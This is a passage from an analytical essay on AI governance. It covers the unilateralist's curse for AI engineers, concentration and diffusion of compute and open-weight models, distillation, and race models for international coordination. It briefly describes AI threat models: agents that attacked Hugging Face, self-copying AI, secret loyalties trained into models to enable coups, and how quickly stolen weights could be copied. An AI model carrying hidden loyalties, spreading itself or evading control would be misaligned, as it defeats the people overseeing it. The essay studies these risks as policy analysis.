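Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the model but thinks society already deals with the problem in many fields. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later tests exist to catch such dangers. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Armstrong gives future AI as an example of all three, so his reassurance about other fields does not extend to AI.

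*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history is full of people who were right to act alone, such as Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that following their principle in the past might not have made the world better. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas found it embarrassing that the principle seemed to tell Galileo to obey the Church.

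They offer several explanations. People may remember the successes better than the failures, as they do with Hutchins and Freund. Past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that a bias towards acting alone was a useful corrective. Humanity may also have been lucky.

The historical examples are also less relevant to AI than they look. Petrov prevented a drastic response, so his case is closer to refusing to attack a data centre than to attacking one. Slaveholders opposed Tubman for reasons other than an honest mistake about the common good, so her case falls outside the model. Galileo's critics could keep arguing with him indefinitely, but nobody could undo a nuclear war that began with an attack on a data centre.

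### When one person should act

Imagine an engineer who becomes convinced that a model in training will escape and kill people. Nobody else at the company seems worried.

The engineer should first find out whether colleagues have seen the same evidence. If they have and still disagree, that is a good reason for doubt. Silence from colleagues who haven't seen it is not evidence either way. The engineer should then take the evidence to people who can test it, as Freund did. This is close to what the principle of conformity recommends.

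What the engineer proposes to do matters just as much. An engineer whose job includes pausing the training should not wait for a vote if the company can resume it the next day. Ten such engineers, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would create a 40% chance of an unnecessary pause, but the company can tolerate one. A sensible rule is to let any one of them stop a test but require several people to approve restarting it.

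Telling outsiders is harder to judge. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them probably thought he should not. Bostrom and his co-authors suggest the imagined vote might include outsiders, such as the public. That seems right for an AI company, whose employees may have money and careers at stake. Reporting to a regulator also leaves the final decision to someone who may know things the engineer does not. Publishing a dangerous model's weights to prove a point would be much worse, because nobody could take them back.

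Sabotage is the hardest option to defend. The company can probably restore the model from a saved copy, and its competitors will carry on in the meantime, so the engineer may gain only a few weeks. The attack could also make the company more secretive and less willing to listen to the next person who raises a concern.

Acting alone may be justified in rare cases. An engineer should pull the plug if doing so would prevent a disaster that is minutes away and nobody else can be reached. Releasing a hunter-killer AI would need far stronger evidence, and an engineer with time to build one almost certainly has time to consult someone else first.

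## How concentrated AI capability is, and how fast it spreads

An engineer who pauses a dangerous model at one company removes the danger only if nobody else can train or run something similar. Very few organisations can train a frontier model. Many more could afford the hardware to run one, but the developer usually keeps the weights private. Almost anyone with a good server can run an older open-weight model, which may already be dangerous. People arguing about whether AI is concentrated often confuse these three abilities, so they can disagree even when both sides' figures are accurate.

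### Who has the chips

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone there and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The remaining 18% or so is in other countries.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the chips are often used by other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which have many other customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

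According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements or to run smaller companies' models, and a newcomer with enough money could rent some of it.

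The leading companies' share of AI compute may grow quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled their compute each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration and doubts that such growth could continue for long, because spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year.

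### What it costs to train a frontier model

Developers rarely publish exact figures, but it is possible to make a rough estimate from the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, C. Suppose that one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2.50 an hour. Then

cost = $2.50 × C / (3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴).

Epoch AI estimates training compute (C) at about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, though it labels both figures speculative. The formula gives a cost of about $115 million for GPT-5 and $870 million for Grok 4. For Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, C is about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the cost about $10 million.

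These sums cover only the training run, not salaries, data or all the experiments that came first, which can cost far more. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented computing in 2025, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026.

A single training run also needs only a small part of the world's compute. At the same speed, 100,000 H100s could do GPT-5's training computation in about 19 days, and the world had the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s in operation at the end of 2025. So compute is scarce for anyone trying to lead the field, but much less scarce for someone who only wants to reproduce last year's best model, although that person would still need to know how to do it.

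### The few companies that make the chips

The supply of advanced chips is even more concentrated than their ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes three essential parts of chip production. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to them. TSMC then joins the two in a step called advanced packaging.

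A government that wanted to limit AI chips without disrupting other electronics would do better to restrict memory or packaging than processors. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of AI chips, took nearly all the high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and about 80% to 85% of the packaging. They took only about 11% of the most advanced processor capacity, because phones and personal computers use it too.

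China cannot yet do without these suppliers. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, owned by SpaceX.

A rule that applied only to new AI chips could soon cover most AI computing power, despite the large number of chips already sold. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If that continued, the total ever sold would also double about every nine months, so the rule would cover roughly half of the total after nine months and three quarters after eighteen. The old chips would keep working, however.

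### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but many arrive anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of China's AI compute. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate draws on indictments and news investigations for the number of chips that went missing from legitimate sales, and on reports from inside China for the number of dealers selling banned chips and the quantities they sold. Trade records offer a separate clue, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

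The main uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI considers detection rates between 10% and 80%, and the estimated total depends heavily on the rate.

A single cluster of 660,000 H100s could do GPT-5's training computation in about three days. In reality the chips have many owners, and some buyers order only 200 or 300 at a time. An order that small is of little use for training a frontier model, but it is enough to run several copies of a very large one. Export controls are therefore much better at limiting who can train a frontier model than who can run one.

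Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which US rules have generally allowed. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly postponed releases because it can get fewer chips.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Once somebody publishes weights comparable to a frontier model's, any organisation that can afford to run them will be able to. The usual measure of how long this takes is the lag between the best closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, and the best open-weight model.

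Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the leading model on each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). It took the best open-weight model available that day and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. It was six months under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score.

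Other measurements use different tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers short hacking tasks and longer attacks on simulated networks. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a separate index for hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compares nine public benchmarks with eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

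| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 on general ability | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |

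The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that some open-weight models look better on public tests than they are. A developer can train a model to do well on a public test without making it equally good at similar work. Private results are probably more useful for judging who could cause or prevent harm, though they come from few tests.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows that early impressions can mislead. When Moonshot announced the model in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. Chen's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026) reported that the testing company Vals AI ranked it second overall.

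A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American governments' testers, reported a large gap in hacking between K3 and the best American models. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 tests on flaws in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so 20 times on average.

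However, K3 completed the whole 32-step attack in one of its ten attempts, an important success that an average can hide. In April, Mythos Preview, which only selected companies could use, had completed it in three of ten. Anyone could download K3 by the end of July, so a less reliable version of the same ability had become public in less than four months.

Moonshot introduced a successor, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and released its weights about two weeks later, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Reports on the model disagreed. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* said the gap between open models and the frontier was narrowing again. Tom's Hardware said Chinese models were falling behind, and noted that K3.1 Pro scored 47 on a general index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

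Both had some evidence. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of command-line work, against 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On a related test of scientific work, K3.1 Pro scored 38.1% and GPT-6 Astra 68.1%. The company behind the general index had also just rebuilt it to make it harder to train for, so its new scores are little help in judging whether the gap has grown since July.

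The best-known Chinese open-weight developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, but companies in other countries also release open weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 at about the same time as K3.1 Pro, and Amazon followed with Ergo in December. An agreement between the United States and China would not automatically cover Mistral.

All these lags compare models that developers have released or let others test. A laboratory may use a better model internally for months, as OpenAI was doing when its agents attacked Hugging Face. If the leaders kept each new model to themselves for three months and open-weight developers published theirs immediately, a measured lag of four months would mean an actual lag of seven. Outsiders cannot correct for this accurately because they don't know what unreleased models the laboratories have.

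### What it takes to run a model

K3.1 Pro is far too big for a home computer. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* puts its weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Nvidia's B300 chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them could hold the compressed model and still have memory left to run it. The chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so many companies, universities and well-funded criminals could afford such a server.

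Using a smaller model can be very cheap. AISI found that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far.

Home computers can eventually run models with abilities similar to those of earlier frontier models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip performed as well as frontier models had a year or less earlier. The small models that Anthropic tested for self-replication are part of the same trend.

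A model that isn't near the frontier can still be dangerous if it can do a particular kind of harm to systems as people actually defend them. In October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was more than six months behind the best closed models at hacking. According to Epoch AI, it could still turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. Better closed models do not remove that threat unless somebody uses them to improve the defence.

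Governments can still influence what developers publish next. Inc. Russia reports that since 16 October, China has required companies to register exports of some AI technologies, including open-weight models. The rule does not apply to weights that were already public.

### Learning from a better model's answers

Much of the spread happens through distillation, in which a developer asks a more capable model many questions and trains its own model to answer similarly, without ever seeing the more capable model's weights. This is cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers from scratch.

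Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers rely on distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The White House accused Moonshot of training on answers from Anthropic's model and using banned Nvidia chips, Inc. Russia reports, while several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. A distilled model might do well on the kinds of question its developer asked the original model and badly on others. But K3 might also be weaker at hacking because Moonshot worked harder on website design.

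The second explanation at least partly fits K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. Colville reports in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the model still came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one important hacking benchmark.

Developers can make distillation harder by watching for suspicious accounts and hiding their models' written reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences in October and that DeepSeek is now struggling with such measures. These defences only slow distillation, because a useful model has to give its customers answers.

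### Theft and leaks

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. If a leading closed model were about the size of K3.1 Pro, an intruder with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the compressed weights in about three hours, or the full version in about twelve. Most organisations would not notice in time, but a developer can make such a theft much harder by limiting how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights, since a transfer this large is hard to disguise.

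A leak can have the same result as publishing a model's weights. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week they were on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could copy them. So even an accurate count of the organisations able to train a frontier model can quickly stop showing who has access to one.

### How quickly a billion-dollar capability gets cheap

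Even without distillation or theft, developers learn to reach the same ability with less computing. *Compute & Hardware* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, falling by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The plausible range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months.

In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) scored higher than the original GPT-4 (March 2023) with about a sixth of the training compute. As a rough check, this comparison also implies that training efficiency improved about 2.8 times a year.

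If a capability costs $1 billion to train today, then after t years it will cost

$1 billion / 2^(12t/8).

To estimate how the number of actors grows as costs fall, suppose that ten organisations can afford $1 billion and that this number doubles each time the price halves. The sizes of large companies follow roughly this pattern, but the starting figure of ten is invented.

| Years from now | Cost | Organisations that could afford it |
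|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 10 |
| 1 | $354 million | 28 |
| 2 | $125 million | 80 |
| 3 | $44 million | 226 |
| 4 | $16 million | 640 |

If costs fell exactly threefold each year, the figures after four years would be about $12 million and 810 organisations. These figures depend heavily on the rate. With a halving time of 14 months, the cost after four years would be $93 million, and with 5 months it would be $1.3 million. Chips also get about 30% more cost-effective each year, which would lower the central estimate from $16 million to about $5.5 million.

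The risks add up even if each organisation is very careful. If each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the total yearly risk would rise from about 1% with ten organisations to 47% with 640.

Most of the 640 organisations that could afford to train such a model would not want to, and many would lack the staff, the data or the legal right to buy the chips. The calculation also leaves out improvements in defences, which over four years might make the capability much less harmful.

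Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. If one organisation publishes its model's weights, the others don't have to pay for training, so the table would stop mattering after the first open release. Distillation, or copying from stronger models, can also cut the compute needed faster than the usual rate of improvement. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. At the usual rate of 2.8 times a year, the compute needed would have fallen by less than half in that time. Some of the difference may come from errors in the estimate for GPT-5, or from an index that overrates open-weight models, but distillation is a plausible part of the explanation.

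### Will the leaders pull away?

Those who expect the leading laboratories to extend their lead point to AI that does AI research. A laboratory with the best model can use it to design the next one, and the one with the most chips can run the most experiments. The laboratory can also keep the new model to itself, so competitors could not learn from its answers. Hendrycks and his co-authors fear a more extreme version of this recursion.

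Resources are already unequal, which gives the argument some support. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that a shortage of compute leaves researchers at Chinese laboratories less free to try new ideas. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

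The opposite forecast is that copying will keep narrowing the gap, as it has for several years. Ideas spread through papers, departing employees and products. Followers avoid the leaders' dead ends, and they can also automate research with an open-weight model only a few months behind. AISI found that the lag in hacking ability shrank from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026, while China had a small fraction of America's compute.

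The gap in ability between the leader and a follower can grow even if the lag in months stays steady. Suppose the leader is 8 points ahead on some index and both gain 2 points a month, so the lag is four months. Automated research then doubles the leader's rate of progress and leaves the follower's unchanged. After a year the leader is 32 points ahead, four times as far as before, but the lag has only doubled to eight months.

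Better evidence would come from private tests that stay the same for several years and measure the difference in ability as well as the time lag. The tests would have to include unreleased models, so the laboratories would need to cooperate. If automated research causes the gap between leading laboratories and followers, the gap should grow even where the follower has enough chips, and it should grow most for the laboratories that have automated the most research.

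The restrictions of late 2026 partly test the other forecast. Tom's Hardware reports an expectation that the lag could grow to nine months as renting chips and distilling models become harder. If it does, that will suggest followers depended heavily on the leaders' chips and model outputs. If Chinese developers keep up anyway, they must have other ways of catching up. Both restrictions tightened at about the same time, so a longer lag would not show which mattered more.

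Those in the lead may not feel able to slow down even if their lead grows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can safely slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing to China would persist after almost any benchmark result, because people would find another area in which China seemed to be ahead.

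### Why concentration cuts both ways

A single skilled engineer and a small coalition are both more effective when dangerous AI capability is concentrated in a few companies. An agreement is easier to reach and to check when it has to bind five companies instead of 640. If all the models capable of some catastrophic act are on a few companies' servers, the company running each model, or that company's government, can also shut it down.

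But the same few companies could become dangerous. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize control of a country. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems could do their jobs, their refusal would no longer stop the coup.

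Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or chief executive might openly replace staff with AI systems that obey only the leader. Someone might secretly train a loyalty into a model, which a government or army would then adopt without knowing about the loyalty. Or a few people might have sole access to much better AI for planning, hacking or designing weapons.

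No group has yet seized power in this way, and courts, rivals and the armed forces would all be obstacles. A plot might also fail because the AI was less reliable than the plotters thought. Still, the danger weakens any plan that depends on one trustworthy laboratory staying far ahead, because a large enough lead would let its leaders ignore whatever agreement had held the others back.

Davidson and his co-authors want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest systems, and outside experts to check models for hidden loyalties. A developer could let a parliament, a court or a rival agency use a model without giving anyone the weights, which avoids the permanent spread that comes with open release. But the developer could cut off access when another body most needed it, unless the law or a separate operator prevented that.

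A hospital or government with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep using it whatever happens to the developer. Being cut off became a practical concern in June 2026, when the United States suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Defenders can also use open-weight models to investigate an attack without being blocked by a hosted model's refusals, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2.

Attackers get the same benefits as defenders when AI capability spreads. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is stronger for security companies with many customers than for hospitals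 that take months to install new software.

The lag gives defenders some time if the leading developers let them use new models first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. AISI describes it as a short window to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the lag is six months, an organisation that needs four months to test and install its defences will be ready two months early, but one that needs a year will be exposed for six months to a model that nobody can switch off everywhere.

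## The argument that global coordination is needed, premise by premise

Once a dangerous model's weights are public, nobody can recall the copies. Many people conclude that states should agree on limits before that happens. At its strongest, the argument runs:

1. A catastrophic AI built anywhere endangers people everywhere.
2. Without binding limits, some capable actor will build one, because restraint is costly while rivals continue.
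3. No countermeasure is dependable once such a system is loose.
4. No single actor can prevent this on everyone's behalf, or should try.
5. Therefore an agreement has to bind every capable actor.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true of the same system. If each premise independently has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 41% (0.8⁴). That may still justify a lot of precaution, since the harm would be so great.

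### Who wanted a slowdown in 2026

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause. Its main reason was the second premise, that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories did not agree on much else. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thinks it is better to have a plan than to panic.

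Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued that AI had begun to speed up AI development, and that the July attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. He proposed outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments.

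OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, as did Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind. But Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that Altman still expected rapid progress, Musk wanted competitors to test each other's models, and Hassabis wanted a standards body, probably with industry funding. A company could support any of these positions without wanting a treaty.

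MIRI wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, which might last decades. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out its case for building the legal and technical means to impose a halt, and then using them. Amodei (2026) rejects this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling a pause infeasible and undesirable and writing that the right choices can make AI's risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts such claims instead of arguing for them.

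Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed a coordinated slowdown and said each company could set its own pace. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, told the companies that if they did not want superintelligence, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it.

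Trump's own position on AI has shifted. On 13 September he accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" (PBS News, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Global News, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*). By 9 November he said he didn't "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States well behind China (*Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails*, 2026). His fear of losing to China has changed less than his view of the danger, and it is the kind of pressure the second premise describes.

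### Does the danger cross borders?

The first premise, that the harm can cross borders, is true of the worst cases but not of everything people call an AI disaster. Software can cross borders, as WannaCry and Palisade's self-copying AI both did, and an engineered disease would too. But an AI that wrecked a country's power grid, or helped a general seize its government, would do most of its harm within that country.

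Some critics think there will be no such cases. Huang put the chance that the world ends in 2030 at 0%, according to TimesLIVE's *Tech leaders and governments split over 'AI doom' fears* (2026). Even if he is right, his estimate doesn't cover later years. Huang has also suggested that AI companies play up security problems because they plan to sell security products. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, calls their proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Trump, by contrast, asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt the companies and entrench them. Even if the companies do profit from their warnings, the warnings could still be true.

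Nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe with any confidence, but Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states have to act anyway. Under the precautionary principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures against irreversible harm. They argue that this principle, combined with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction.

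Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and his co-authors acknowledge. Delay can also do irreversible harm. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a long halt to AI might cause many such deaths. Precaution therefore supports limits with small downsides much more clearly than limits with large ones. A ban on AI help with biological weapons is worth having even if the danger is small, but a halt lasting decades makes sense only if the danger is large.

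### A race in which caution loses

The best-known model behind the second premise comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's s is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

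Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins safely, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's ability, including its own, each does best by choosing

s = μ / (ne), up to a maximum of 1.

If everyone's ability is public, what matters is the leader's lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, and that victory would be worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team will therefore cut corners whenever s is above Δ/e, which means that the leader can afford only

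s = Δ / e, again up to a maximum of 1.

With μ = 1, these formulas give the following average risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everyone knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does knowledge of each other's progress, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. If this is right, states that share information about their progress without also agreeing on limits could make the race more dangerous.

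The model is too simple for its percentages to be taken literally. It has one race, one winner and no chance to make a deal, and safety never helps a team go faster. Real companies have sometimes been more careful than their competitors required. OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and Anthropic promised to admit outside evaluators whether or not anyone else did. These examples support Sacks's point that companies can restrain themselves. But a two-week pause is a small sacrifice, and the premise is much more plausible when restraint would make a company lose its place among the leaders.

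Huang and Zuckerberg think legal liability already gives companies enough reason to be careful. It probably does for ordinary damage, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $200 billion, but the company can expect to pay at most $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to worry about only a twentieth of the harm. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Domestic law can do better by requiring precautions in advance, but only for companies within its reach.

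### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by racing, whatever the other does. A stag hunt is more hopeful, because a side that trusts the others to hold back does best by holding back too. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, though each is tempted to chase a passing hare.

The race to build AI could be either, depending on how dangerous it is. Suppose two states each get 60 if both hold back. A state that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 10, and if both race, each gets 50. A catastrophe gives everyone 0. Let its chance be 20% if one state races and 30% if both do, or, in a more dangerous world, 50% and 60%. One state's average results, with these invented figures, are:

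| Danger | This state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Hold back | 60 | 8 |
| Lower | Race | 80 | 35 |
| Higher | Hold back | 60 | 5 |
| Higher | Race | 50 | 20 |

In the less dangerous world this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and each ends up with 35 instead of 60. An agreement would need penalties or payments to hold. In the more dangerous world it is a stag hunt, and an agreement might need only good evidence that the other side is keeping to it. The dividing line between the two worlds is a 40% chance of catastrophe when one state races alone.

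Governments act on their beliefs about the danger. If one government believes the lower figure and its rival believes the higher, the first will race, and the second will then race too. Persuading a rival's leaders that the danger is real could therefore matter as much as inspecting their data centres. The heads of AI companies who say they would slow down together sound like players in a stag hunt. Trump's public statements sound more like those of a player in a prisoner's dilemma, and his government would have to sign the agreement.

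Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma with many players and judges it harder to resolve than nuclear arms control. His evidence includes the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks about governing such weapons. But countries already at war are a poor guide to how countries would behave when they still have something to lose from a war. Dasdan also treats restraint as all or nothing, whereas Amodei argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

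Repeated dealings often keep people honest, since a cheat loses the benefits of future cooperation. But this works badly if they can't see what the others are doing, or if the current round might be the last. A state that expected a permanent advantage from winning would think it was in the last round.

### Whether resilience could replace restriction

Whether the third premise holds depends on how far the AI has spread. Operators can switch off a system running on their own machines. The case in which Vermeer found no reliable remedy was an AI that had spread around the world. Better defences might change that, but Barnett and Scher are pessimistic because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to use than to defend against.

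Frelinger and Mueller proposed RAND's AGI Rideout strategy in April 2026. They argue that believing the first to get AGI will gain an overwhelming advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. They argue that this approach, which draws on what steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, would give the country more choices whatever course AI took.

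The United States could start building resilience now without other countries' agreement. This would also make the race less dangerous, because a country that can survive coming second has less reason to cut corners, which amounts to a lower e in the race model. But the strategy mainly addresses hostile states. Defences against another country's army may do little against an AI that no country controls, and they would leave less prepared countries exposed. Resilience therefore does not replace an agreement, though it makes one less urgent and probably easier to reach.

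### Whether a leading state should stay ahead

The fourth premise rules out a pivotal act, for the reasons already given. A milder alternative is for the United States to keep its lead and use some of it for safety. Anthropic thinks safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States keeps its advantage in computing power. Amodei hopes that widening the lead over three to five years would leave more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He supports tighter chip export controls for this reason.

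The race model partly supports them, since a leader with a bigger Δ can act more safely. But e matters just as much. If export controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and the resulting hostility raised e from 0.4 to 0.6, the leader's safety would stay at 0.5. There are signs of that hostility. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The newspaper's criticism doesn't settle the Chinese government's position, but it is discouraging.

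Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the value of a lead without showing it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in and how long it would last. He also asks why we should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

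Barnett and Scher rate four broad strategies by the risks they carry:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
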